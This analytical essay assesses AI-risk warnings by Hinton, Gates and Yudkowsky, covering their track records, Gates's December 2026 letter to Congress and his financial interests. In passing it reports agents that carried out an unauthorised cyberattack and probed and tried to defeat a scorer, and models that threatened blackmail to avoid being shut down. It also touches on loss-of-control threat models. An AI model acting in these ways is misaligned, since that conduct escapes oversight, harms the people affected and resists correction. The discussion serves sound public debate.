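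The evidence from successive AI models has its own problem, because any two things that improve over time will be correlated. Suppose five generations of a model score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 at translation and 5, 20, 45, 60 and 85 at writing sonnets. The correlation is above 0.99, but it would be just as high if the developers had worked on each skill separately. Alexander's remark about special training is therefore the important part. If skills improve when nobody has trained them, something they share is improving, and skills that matter for gaining control could improve too.

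The Hugging Face attack partly supports each man's argument. The agents were skilled hackers, yet they spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI probably never ran, because they had read about it and couldn't see whether it existed. They also confidently mispredicted when their machines would restart. This is a strong example for Pinker of ability limited by ignorance of the world. But the agents responded by setting traps to record how the scorer behaved, and eventually learned part of the command that started it. Any AI that can observe and experiment can gain the knowledge that comes only from doing so, and 1,200 agents working in parallel can do a lot of both.

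They also did all this without exchanging weights. They communicated in words, as people do, though they often understood one another from fragments too short to mean much to an outsider. METR suggests that being copies of the same model may have given them shared context. Shared context is a weaker advantage than the one Hinton describes, and it was enough for them to organise hundreds of agents in a few days.

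Hinton's argument requires only that AI be better than people at whatever gaining control involves. Pinker is right to reject the idea of an omniscient AI, but that doesn't refute Hinton. Alexander has shown that it is risky to bet on any particular skill staying out of AI's reach, but not that the skills for control will arrive together with mathematics. In mathematics, a program can often check an answer in seconds and a model can practise indefinitely. In persuasion, politics or running a factory, feedback is slower and mistakes do more harm.

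### What rests on Hinton's expertise

Readers can check much of Hinton's argument without trusting him. The arithmetic about the off switch needs only multiplication. Any engineer who trains large models can confirm that copies learn by combining changes to their weights. Other laboratories can repeat the Palisade experiment, and Google DeepMind's researchers did repeat a version of it. Readers can also look for their own examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. But OpenAI holds the Hugging Face records, so readers have to rely on METR, rather than Hinton, for the agents' motives.

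Hinton's expertise matters most for his judgements that digital networks will come to learn better than brains do and that training can't yet be relied on to make a network care about people. Both fall within his own field, but other experts of the same standing disagree. Hinton shared his Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bengio is alarmed too, and Constantin reports that Bengio and Hinton signed a letter in October 2026 asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. LeCun has long dismissed the fear that AI will take over, so a reader can't choose between them by deferring to the prize alone.

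Hinton's views on timing and likelihood have weaker support. He told the Guardian that people have only "a couple of years" to adapt, and he has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, a figure that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang calls unscientific. Neither number follows from the argument about subgoals, which would be equally valid if superintelligence were fifty years away. Both depend on how fast companies will move and what governments will do, and those questions are outside his field.

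## Gates's warnings of 2026 and his financial interests

Gates worries mainly about people losing their jobs and about criminals using AI. Most of what he warns about could happen even if no AI ever sought control, and readers can already compare some of his claims about jobs and crime with evidence. He came to his present view late and has a far larger fortune than Hinton or Yudkowsky, so critics have more of his background to examine.

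### What Gates said from 2023 to December 2026

In 2023 Gates thought the risks of AI were real but manageable. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reports that he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity, saying, "It's not as grim as some people think." The same year he told ABC News that he opposed pausing AI development because a pause would hold back only the people who observed it. "You definitely want the good guys to have strong AI," he said in the interview, which Hutchinson (2026) recalls in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*.

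According to Fortune (2026), Gates was suggesting by January 2026 that employers might shorten working hours instead of laying people off, and that society might keep AI out of some areas altogether. His main statement was an essay of nearly 6,000 words, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, published on 26 August. It described three large risks: many jobs will disappear for good, AI will help criminals and governments do more harm, and AI companions could replace human relationships and stunt children's development. He still expected great benefits, such as better advice for poor farmers. But in an interview for *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026), he said the current course carried "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

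In September he said on *Meet the Press* that AI was powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths". Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, introduces this as a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, which goes further than the quoted words. A billion people is about an eighth of the world's population, and Gates added that it was "pretty hard to get to 100%". He was talking about people with ill intent using AI, not about an AI acting on its own. His claim that AI is powerful enough to drive such events also leaves open how likely they are.

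The letter to Congress followed on 4 December. Stan lists its seven requests in Gates's order, and each request depends on a claim a reader could examine separately.

| Step | What Gates asks for | What the request assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawmakers and their staff use AI in their own work | AI is reliable enough for work on bills and budgets |
| 2 | Pilots of AI in public services, with human help kept | AI makes benefits and healthcare easier to obtain |
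| 3 | One executive-branch office to direct AI policy | Existing agencies can't coordinate well enough |
| 4 | Better job tracking, retraining, and tax rules that favour employment | AI will remove many jobs, some for good |
| 5 | Safety evaluations shared before release, powers for regulators, incident reports | Companies won't restrain themselves enough |
| 6 | Federal standards for AI companions used by minors, with age checks | Companions can harm children |
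| 7 | Stronger cyber and biological defences, with an early warning system | Attackers will gain more from AI than present defences can handle |

The first two steps would increase the use of AI, so Gates has not simply turned against the technology. But his forecast became stronger between the essay and the letter. In August he expected AI to soon be substantially better than humans at "many tasks", as worded in an abridged copy, *Guest essay*. In December he expected it to be better at "most tasks". He gave nearly the same reason both times, that researchers are building models that can check their own work and improve themselves. That reason supports "many" better than "most", since work that a model can check itself may be only part of what people do.

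### His reasons for changing his mind

In a New York Times interview, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), Gates named three occasions when technology had stunned him. In 1980 he saw a graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons that personal computers later adopted. In 2022 OpenAI's leaders came to his house to demonstrate what became ChatGPT. In 2026 he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at coding, the subject he knows best.

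He also thinks companies are ignoring their own warning signs. He told GeekWire that people in AI used to name developments that would make them stop and think: easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, machines that people depend on emotionally, large job losses, and loss of control over AI itself. In his view, the industry is now "in the process of crossing" all of them. Readers can check the claim about past warnings against what each company promised, but the claim about crossing them is harder to check, because "in the process of crossing" could describe almost any progress towards a threshold. Fortune (2026) noted that his essay gave no specific example of AI's great advances.

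Another reason is what people in the industry tell him privately. He says they are very worried but that colleagues tell them to keep quiet while their companies are raising money. In one interview he said he didn't really know anybody who was not concerned, and in another he made an exception for "Elon", presumably Elon Musk. The executives he means could confirm or deny his account, but until they do, readers have only his word for it, and the people he knows may not be typical.

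Gates had also expected loss of control to be a problem for the distant future, but he is no longer sure. He mentioned a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Gates is deferring to a specialist, so his agreement adds little to what Greenblatt said. A reader who wants to judge that risk would do better to examine Greenblatt's reasons.

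Parts of Gates's position are old. He first proposed a robot tax nine years ago, long before the systems that now alarm him existed. His view of a pause has changed less than it seems. In 2023 he objected to a pause that only some developers would observe. In August he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but didn't expect one. The two views are consistent, though he would now like slower progress if everyone slowed down together.

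### Sorting the claims by when anyone can check them

| Claim | When a reader can check it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| AI has reduced employment among young workers in exposed jobs | Now | Employment by age and occupation |
| Attackers have begun to use AI | Now | Documented incidents |
| US tax rules favour buying a robot over hiring a person | Now | Payroll taxes and deductions for equipment |
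| AI will be better than people at most tasks | Later | Comparisons on a broad sample of real work |
| Robots will compete for some construction and hospitality work by 2030 | Later | Robots doing that work at a competitive cost |
| Job losses will not reverse when the economy recovers | Later | Employment after the next recovery |
| Some work should stay with humans | A value judgement | Reasons for valuing human work |

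The robot forecast is among his most checkable, because Gates gives both a date and two industries. His unemployment forecast is vaguer and easy to overstate. The summary line of *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now* (Fried, 2026) describes him as saying that the US must prepare for job losses on the scale of the Depression. But in the August essay, Gates recalled that US unemployment was about 25% in 1933 and wrote that AI "may not reach this level". He predicted that the losses would last, because the new jobs will mostly require skills that take years to learn. A year of 10% unemployment would therefore not refute him, but it would count against him if displaced workers quickly found comparable jobs.

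Gates doesn't say what unemployment rate, by what year, would lead him to admit that he was wrong, yet he demands such a commitment from the White House. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, AI companies may voluntarily submit their strongest models for government testing before release. Gates asked GeekWire what threshold the testers were looking for and what anyone would do when a model crossed it. Congress could likewise ask him what level of job losses he is looking for and what anyone would do when losses reached it.

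The value judgements need a different kind of answer. Gates proposes a category of work called "Human Reserved", which machines could do but people would choose to keep for themselves. He compares this to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but decide not to. He gives the example of a robot telling a patient that she has an incurable disease. No experiment can show that this would be wrong, though a survey could show how patients feel about it. He also argues for reserving some jobs on economic grounds, because a 55-year-old construction worker can't easily become a carer. That argument does depend on facts, including how many such workers could retrain and how much more everyone else would pay for buildings.

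### Job losses so far

Gates wrote in August that AI was already affecting white-collar jobs "modestly". His evidence was that employment had fallen significantly among young workers in jobs that AI could easily do, but not among their older colleagues. In December he still described the effect as relatively small, according to Marsano.

The "small" part of this claim fits a note from Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, that Fortune reported in January. The firm's economists wrote that companies did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. They suspected that some employers were blaming AI for layoffs actually caused by past over-hiring, because investors like to hear about AI. An employer's statement that AI made a job unnecessary is therefore weak evidence that it did.

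The two findings are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. If young workers in exposed jobs make up 3% of a country's workforce, and employment among them falls by 15%, total employment falls by 0.45%. That loss is serious for the people concerned, but it could be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in national employment.

The gap between young and older workers doesn't prove that AI is responsible, however. When business is slow, employers often stop hiring before they dismiss anybody, which hurts the young most. Suppose employment falls by 12% among young workers in jobs exposed to AI and doesn't change among their older colleagues. If it also falls by 8% among young workers in jobs that AI can't do, AI could account for only four of the 12 percentage points. If it doesn't fall in those other jobs, AI becomes a much better explanation. Gates's comparison leaves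 out young workers in jobs that AI can't do, but labour statisticians could add them.

So Gates's account of the present holds up, mainly because he claims so little. It only slightly supports his forecast, since people who expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys could also accept a modest early loss of jobs among beginners.

### Better than people at most tasks

Gates explains why small job losses now could precede large ones. In the longer extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio published as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), he expects the largest change when AI can do a job with almost no errors, because employers will no longer need people to supervise it. Once one company cuts its prices this way, competitors will have to follow.

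A simple calculation supports the first part of this. Suppose a job consists of 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish the job without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), so someone has to check all its work. At 99.99% per step, it will succeed 99% of the time, and an employer might check only a sample. A model can therefore improve for years without replacing many people and then replace them quickly. This also makes the forecast harder to test early, because both Gates and his critics would expect few job losses today. A better early sign is whether companies need steadily fewer people to supervise a given amount of AI work, as they should if Gates is right.

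"Most tasks" could also mean several things. If AI is better than a clerk at seven of her ten tasks, it is better at most of them. But those seven may take up only a third of her week, in which case she still has most of her job. Gates doesn't say whether he is counting kinds of task, hours or wages.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a single test of AI on real professional work from 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol got through far more records than the three investigators could have read, but its judgements tended to favour the agents, so the investigators couldn't simply rely on them. AI has gone further in mathematics, as the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows. These cases support "many tasks" but don't settle whether "most" is right. They also fit the idea that AI improves fastest at work whose results can be checked quickly. Gates's own surprise came from programming, where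 someone can usually run a program to see whether it works.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

In the letter, Gates warned of AI-aided attacks on banks and hospitals, according to The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026). AI can already carry out a serious cyberattack, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But no criminal directed them, so the attack is better evidence for Gates's briefer point that AI systems occasionally act in ways their designers did not intend.

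His stronger claim is that attackers are gaining powerful new abilities faster than defenders can fix the weaknesses. He bases this on the fears of "the smartest cybersecurity experts I know", whom he doesn't name. Someone could check it by comparing how long attackers take to exploit a newly discovered flaw with how long organisations take to repair it. If attackers went from needing thirty days to needing five, while organisations still took twenty, defenders would have gone from ten days ahead to fifteen days behind.

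The day before he published the letter, Gates told an Axios conference that he expected significant cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years. Anyone can count headlines, but the count would also rise if journalists became more interested in AI. He would have made a better forecast by specifying the damage, such as a hospital turning away patients or a bank closing for a day.

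Gates's claim about biological misuse is his most serious and the hardest for the public to check. He told the New York Times that a few people with access to advanced AI might be enough to develop new pathogens. He wants governments to monitor any model that can design new molecules, including those that companies give away. Testers can study how much such a model would help someone develop a pathogen, but they can't responsibly publish everything they learn. Readers have to accept part of the answer on trust, so it matters who pays the testers and whether they are free to publish results that the developer dislikes. Gates's fame doesn't make the claim easier to check. His decades of funding work on infectious disease give him access to good advice, but a reader would still want to hear from the advisers.

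### An expert who accepts the diagnosis

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told ABC News that Gates "has the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places". Etzioni was the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, which was funded by Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft with Gates.

In August, Gates proposed a tax on tokens, the small units in which AI companies measure and bill for the use of their models. Etzioni could accept a tax on robots that replace workers, but he objects to this one. He compares it to taxing keystrokes on a typewriter, because tokens measure effort, not how many workers are displaced. For example, a hospital might use 100 million tokens to check scans without dismissing anyone, while a call centre uses one million to replace ten people. A flat tax would cost the hospital a hundred times as much.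 Gates partly anticipated this, writing that the tax should not slow down beneficial uses such as cheaper medicine. But then officials would have to decide which uses are beneficial, and companies would have a reason to describe theirs that way.

Etzioni also worries that a tax on American tokens would send customers to Chinese models. This is close to Gates's 2023 argument that a pause would hurt only those who paused. Dismissing the tax because Gates once reasoned differently would be a "you too" fallacy, but supporters of the tax still have to answer the objection. An international agreement would answer it, and Gates wants one, but he also doubts that countries will agree to slow down. The objection applies for as long as the US acts alone.

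Gates responds to the general complaint that such taxes are inefficient by arguing that work has a value beyond what it produces, and that a society with so much innovation can tolerate "a little inefficiency". This value judgement depends on a forecast. Someone who shares the value can still ask how much inefficiency a given tax would cause for each job it saved. In the letter, Gates asks more broadly for tax rules that favour employment, which could include measures that Etzioni might prefer.

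Etzioni and Gates also disagree about whether to create new agencies. Etzioni thinks existing US agencies can do the job with the right policies, and that creating new ones conflicts with Gates's warning that there is no time to move slowly. Gates replies in effect that no existing agency covers the whole problem, since a labour department has expertise in jobs but not in safety testing. Neither man is a specialist in public administration, and their agreement about the risks doesn't settle this question.

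### What Gates owns

Gates has parted with most of his Microsoft shares. According to Bloomberg's *What If Bill Gates Hadn't Sold His Microsoft Shares?*, he had the equivalent of 2.06 billion shares in 1998 and had sold the vast majority by the time he left the company's board in 2020. Liverance (2026), in *Bill Gates Parted With Most of His Microsoft Shares*, cites Microsoft filings showing that he held 1.1 billion shares in 2004 and 298 million in 2014.

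Gates's present stake in Microsoft is uncertain. The company's filings don't have to list a shareholder who is not on the board and owns less than 5% of its stock, as Liverance explains in the case of former chief executive Steve Ballmer. Zonebourse, a French financial database, lists Gates with about 103 million shares, or 1.39% of the company, worth some $38 billion in June 2026. It dates the holding to 13 March 2026, exactly six years after Microsoft announced that he was leaving the board, so the count may be an old one. If the figure is still right, he has a large interest in Microsoft, though most of his wealth is elsewhere. Nairametrics (2026), citing Bloomberg's index, put his fortune at $102 billion in April and reported that most of it is in Cascade Investment, his private holding company.

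When Gates left Microsoft's board, the company said that he would continue as technology adviser to its chief executive, Satya Nadella (Microsoft, 2020). Gates told the New York Times that he is no longer driven by the profit incentives of running a business, and he avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name in that interview.

The trust that holds the Gates Foundation's endowment has sold all its Microsoft shares. According to GeekWire, it began selling in late 2023 and sold the last 7.7 million shares early in 2026 for about $3.2 billion. The trust is legally separate from the foundation, and GeekWire reports that the sale did not reflect a loss of confidence in Microsoft. The sale removes one possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't show what Gates personally owns or what he thinks of AI shares.

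*Bill Gates Just Warned AI Will Erase Jobs* (Liverance, 2026) describes some current holdings of Gates and the trust. Cascade owns about 38% of Republic Services, a waste-collection company, and the trust owns shares in two other waste companies, railways and makers of heavy machinery. Because Gates has owned Republic since 1999 and has never connected these holdings with AI, Liverance cautions against reading them as a bet on work that software can't do. Cascade also has private assets, which share filings don't reveal, so the public record can't rule out that Gates owns parts of AI companies. Its energy investments could profit from the growth of data centres.

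### Which way his interests point

| Interest | What in his proposals could hurt it | What in his proposals could help it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft shares | Taxes on AI use, delays before release | Government use of AI, rules that smaller rivals can't afford |
| Waste, rail and machinery companies | A tax on robots that could replace their workers or that they might sell | Very little |
| Energy investments | Slower growth in demand from data centres | Wider use of AI in government |
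| The foundation's work | Rules that delay useful medical or farming tools | Public support for AI that serves poor people |

Of Gates's financial interests, critics are most likely to raise Microsoft, which the proposals could both hurt and help. A token tax would fall on customers of Microsoft's AI services, but the first two steps in the letter would have Congress and public agencies use more AI, which Microsoft could sell them.

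Safety rules are harder to classify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluating a new model cost $10 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $100 billion, but 20% for a start-up with $50 million, and the rule could keep the start-up out of the market. If the rule applied only to the most powerful models, most start-ups would never have to pay. Fried reports that Gates also wants to prohibit the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove their safeguards. That would mainly restrict developers who publish their models for anyone to modify, and would favour companies that sell access to models they keep on their own computers. It would also be a sensible rule if removable safeguards are as dangerous as Gates thinks. The benefit to large companies is a reason to examine the rule more closely, and doing so would require assessing the danger.

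Gates comes closest to arguing against his own financial interest when he calls for taxes on automation, but this doesn't cost him very much. He has promised to give away nearly all his wealth over two decades, so a fall in his investments would mostly reduce what he can donate. The tax might also never pass. His finances therefore make it hard to explain the whole warning as a way of making money, but they don't make his admissions especially informative either.

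### His reputation

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the release of Jeffrey Epstein's emails in early 2026 drew new attention to Gates's dealings with him, and that disclosures of infidelity had also damaged Gates's reputation. On 10 June, the House Oversight Committee interviewed Gates for nearly six hours in its Epstein investigation. He took part voluntarily, and GeekWire notes that he "has not been accused of any wrongdoing".

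Someone who distrusts Gates because of these matters may have reason to doubt the claims that depend on his word, chiefly those about what executives tell him in private. But these matters have no bearing on employment among young workers or on whether a token tax would drive customers abroad.

His business record is relevant to a different part of the letter, where he proposes rules that affect competition. In 2000 a court found that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran it, and Gates concedes that this history and his wealth may make him a flawed messenger. Lawmakers could reasonably remember the case when they consider those rules, and ask a competition economist to review them.

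### If the letter were anonymous

An anonymous letter would lose some of its evidence. "In private, they're very worried" would mean little from a writer who may never have met an AI executive, and the remark that Claude programs better than "I" do would be useless unless readers knew how well the writer programs.

Removing the name would not remove the conflict of interest, because readers would have to allow for the possibility that an AI company wrote the letter. If a reader thinks the author is equally likely to be the disinterested expert or the interested speaker from the earlier example, averaging the figures for the two gives a 0.85 chance that the author asserts a claim if it is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, which raises the probability of a claim from 20% to about 35%. The interested speaker's word would raise it to 27%, and the expert's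 to 50%.

The letter would also have received far less attention if a stranger had written it. Gates's fame probably explains why newspapers covered his seven steps within hours, and without it lawmakers might never have read them. Such attention can help someone with a sound argument, but a famous person can get it just as easily with a poor one.

The employment figures, the arithmetic of errors and the case for reserving some work for people would be just as strong or weak if Gates were not the author. So would Etzioni's objections.

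## The forecasts of Yudkowsky and Hinton and the odds they give

Unlike Gates's claims about jobs and crime, Yudkowsky and Hinton's largest claims concern something that has never happened, so people often judge the two men by how well they have predicted other things. Track records are especially appealing when experts disagree. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts held fundamentally different views of how the cold war was going. That made him doubt what "expert" meant, and he went on to collect experts' forecasts and score them against events.

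A track record is evidence about a person, so it matters to a claim only as far as a reader relies on that person's word. The disinterested expert in the earlier example had a 0.8 chance of asserting a claim if it was true and a 0.2 chance if it was false. If her record shows that she raises false alarms more readily, and the 0.2 should be 0.5, her likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.6. Her word then raises the probability of a claim from 20% to 29% instead of 50%. Checking her whole argument screens off her record, as it does her authority, so a reader who finds that the argument has a ratio of 3 ends at 43% with either record.

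Nobody can fully check the last two premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone and that developers would get no second attempt. Anyone who accepts them partly because they trust Yudkowsky's judgement has good reason to ask how good his judgement has been in the past.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, took up that question in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", in which, by Garfinkel's summary, he put the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone at virtually 100%. Garfinkel thought that many people were adopting this view because it was Yudkowsky's. Garfinkel's own estimate for this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still called extremely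 high.

He listed five predictions or judgements that he considered dramatic and overconfident.

| When | What Yudkowsky thought | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default | Wrong |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would build an AI that rewrote itself and soon took over | Unsettled, but progress so far has needed vast computing power and data |
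| Early 2010s | The arguments justified roughly a 50% chance of doom | Depends on how strong the arguments were |
| 2016 | A theorem about rational choice tells us how advanced AI will behave | Disputed |

Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction was about machines that build things atom by atom. He was virtually certain that someone would deliberately misuse them, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first tried to build advanced AI itself. In 2001 the institute was also developing a programming language, Flare, which according to its documentation would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

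The 2008 example, from a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, has the most bearing on the present warning. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most, while Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated knowledge. Hanson's view looks better on that point. Garfinkel also reports Yudkowsky as suggesting that the economy could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. A footnote quotes Yudkowsky's more hedged wording, which allowed some years to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology and more after that. Hanson also had misses. He praised Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

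Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this record into account. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel says Yudkowsky did so because he had failed to see how hard it would be to make AI safe, not because he had forecast badly.

Garfinkel concludes that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He doesn't conclude that the estimates are wrong, and he encourages people to read the arguments. He also acknowledges that Yudkowsky has published his reasoning at great length and has often warned against too much deference.

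### Replies to Garfinkel

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and one commenter compared it to a bad school essay. Garfinkel answers that very few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation in response and devote years to it. The example is relevant because it resembles Yudkowsky's present view. But people can learn a lot in 25 years, so the 1999 and 2001 predictions deserve less weight than the 2008 debate, when he was in his late twenties.

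The complaint about selective examples is stronger, and Garfinkel himself called the list cherry-picked in the post. He later said he had chosen the first examples that came to mind, and he suspected that more thought would have turned up better predictions. Nobody can work out a success rate without a full count, since two clear failures out of four confident predictions would be a far worse record than two out of forty. The list does show that Yudkowsky has been very confident and badly wrong about when a transformative technology would arrive and what it would do.

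Some of Yudkowsky's critics also want a track record to include only formally scored forecasts that give a probability and a date. This rule is reasonable, but it would exclude most of Garfinkel's examples as well as Yudkowsky's successes.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in a long reply to Garfinkel that Yudkowsky's most important success was taking the danger of AI seriously when hardly anyone else did. He wrote that predicting in a new field is much harder than forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry." People with clean records often have them because they never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and then give his general outlook more weight than almost anyone's. He thought the effective altruism community's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years was better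 evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

Hinton gives some independent support for this credit. In a June 2025 podcast interview, which The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025) transcribes, he said he had been slow to see that AI might become more intelligent than people and that others had recognised this twenty years earlier. The effective altruists provide weaker support, because Garfinkel thought many of them were deferring to Yudkowsky instead of judging his arguments.

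Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky is original but denies that this makes his probabilities reliable. The first person to take seriously the idea that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some people are early because they are too confident. Garfinkel also denies that Yudkowsky's influence is evidence of his reliability. He imagines that Yudkowsky never published a word and that a freak magnetic storm planted the same ideas in people's heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but readers who somehow learned what he had believed would have just as much reason to trust him.

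How much this matters depends on what the reader has to decide. Ngo thought that learning Yudkowsky was twice as confident as he should be would seldom change a funder's decision, because so much else about such grants is uncertain. Another commenter disagreed, using the example of pandemics. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an engineered plague from doing so matters in only one future out of 10,000. If AI is 50% likely to kill everyone, it matters in half of them, so the case for that work is 5,000 times stronger. Ngo replied that a funder can't borrow one number from Yudkowsky and ignore his other beliefs, such as his pessimism about whether money spent on AI safety would help. Ngo has a point, but the example shows that a reader who adopts Yudkowsky's number needs it to be accurate, and Yudkowsky's record gives the least reason to trust his numbers when they are extreme.

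Garfinkel changed his mind about part of his post. He said he would either defend the conclusion about deference properly or drop it, and call the post "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates", a title that would fit what he had found.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky gave a probability and a date for one of his later forecasts. In late 2021 he argued with Paul Christiano about whether AI would change the world gradually or suddenly. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until shortly before the end, and Christiano expected steady acceleration. These look alike in the near term, so the two men had trouble finding anything to bet on. But they disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school pupils. Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI could win gold by 2025 at more than 16%, and Christiano put it at less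 than 8%.

In July 2025, AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had. A reader who had thought the two equally good guides to AI's progress in mathematics should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. But both men had thought the result unlikely, and Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, and neither model solved it.

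The forecast was about ability, so it is little evidence of whether AI will want to harm anyone. On that subject Christiano has moved some way towards Yudkowsky. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Garfinkel had suggested that people who accept a view they once resisted show some open-mindedness. By that standard, Christiano's warning is more informative than another from Yudkowsky, who would have given it anyway.

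### Huang's attack on Hinton's predictions

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made a much broader charge against Hinton on a New York Times podcast in September 2026. According to Constantin, Huang said, "All of his predictions have been wrong." *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang also said of people who predict AI doom that "their track record is horrible".

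A single correct prediction refutes the claim that all of someone's predictions were wrong. Hinton's biggest prediction was that neural networks would work. In the June 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said he had promoted them for about fifty years, when few researchers believed they could.

Today's leading AI systems are all neural networks, so Huang's claim is false as stated. It might still be mostly true, and Hinton's dated predictions are a better way to judge whether it is.

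| Date | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI would beat radiologists at reading images within five years, so people should stop training as radiologists | AI is widespread in radiology, but there are more radiologists than before |
| October 2023 | AI could learn to manipulate people to stop them switching it off | Seen in safety tests |
| July 2025 | A 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years | Open until 2045 |
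| December 2025 | AI would improve in 2026 and become able to replace many other jobs | It improved, but employment has changed little |

The radiology forecast is the clearest failure. OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts* reports Huang's point that the number of radiologists has risen since 2016. The New York Times found in 2025 that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had grown by 55%. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that radiologists are still in short supply, although AI is now used in nearly every part of their work. Hinton had allowed in 2016 that his forecast might take ten years to come true instead of five, but ten years have now passed. He has since admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis, which is only part of the job.

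In his radiology forecast, Hinton was closer to the truth about what AI would be able to do than about what would happen as a result. His extinction warning also infers consequences from abilities, so readers should be more cautious about accepting that inference on his word. Huang also argues that frightening forecasts do harm, for example by putting young people off college. Anyone who gave up radiology on Hinton's advice did lose a good career, but the harm a forecast does is not evidence that it is false.

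Hinton's 2023 prediction, which Hogg (2023) reported in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, has proved more accurate. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, quotes Hinton saying that models have since threatened to blackmail people who were going to turn them off. The forecast was correct but not very risky, since Hinton had said only that AI "could" learn to manipulate people, and the models made these threats in tests that researchers had designed.

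Ma (2025) reported the December forecast in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*. The forecast is hard to score because AI could be able to replace workers without actually replacing them. Hinton's errors don't all lean towards alarm, since by his own account he was late to recognise that AI might outstrip people. Yudkowsky's failures on Garfinkel's list all lean towards alarm.

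Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies much of the AI industry with its chips and has become the world's most valuable company because of the AI boom. He therefore has a strong interest in keeping people calm about AI, so his assurances are weak evidence that it is safe. That interest doesn't affect the number of radiologists, however. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes Huang's own forecast of "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world. Huang faults Hinton's 10% for having no basis in science, but he gives no more basis for 0%, a forecast that requires far more certainty.

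Hinton replied to Huang in the Guardian. Constantin reports that Hinton said he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. That is a fair answer to the charge of failed predictions, but if the 10% to 20% isn't a prediction, no event can show that it was right either.

### What the odds refer to

Hinton has described the danger in different ways at different times.

| When | Figure | Event |
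|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Between "naught percent and 100 percent" | AI wipes out humanity |
| June 2025 | 10% to 20% | AI wipes out humanity |
| July 2025 | 20% | Catastrophic harm within 20 years |
| September 2026 | Well above 1% and well below 99% | People lose control of AI |

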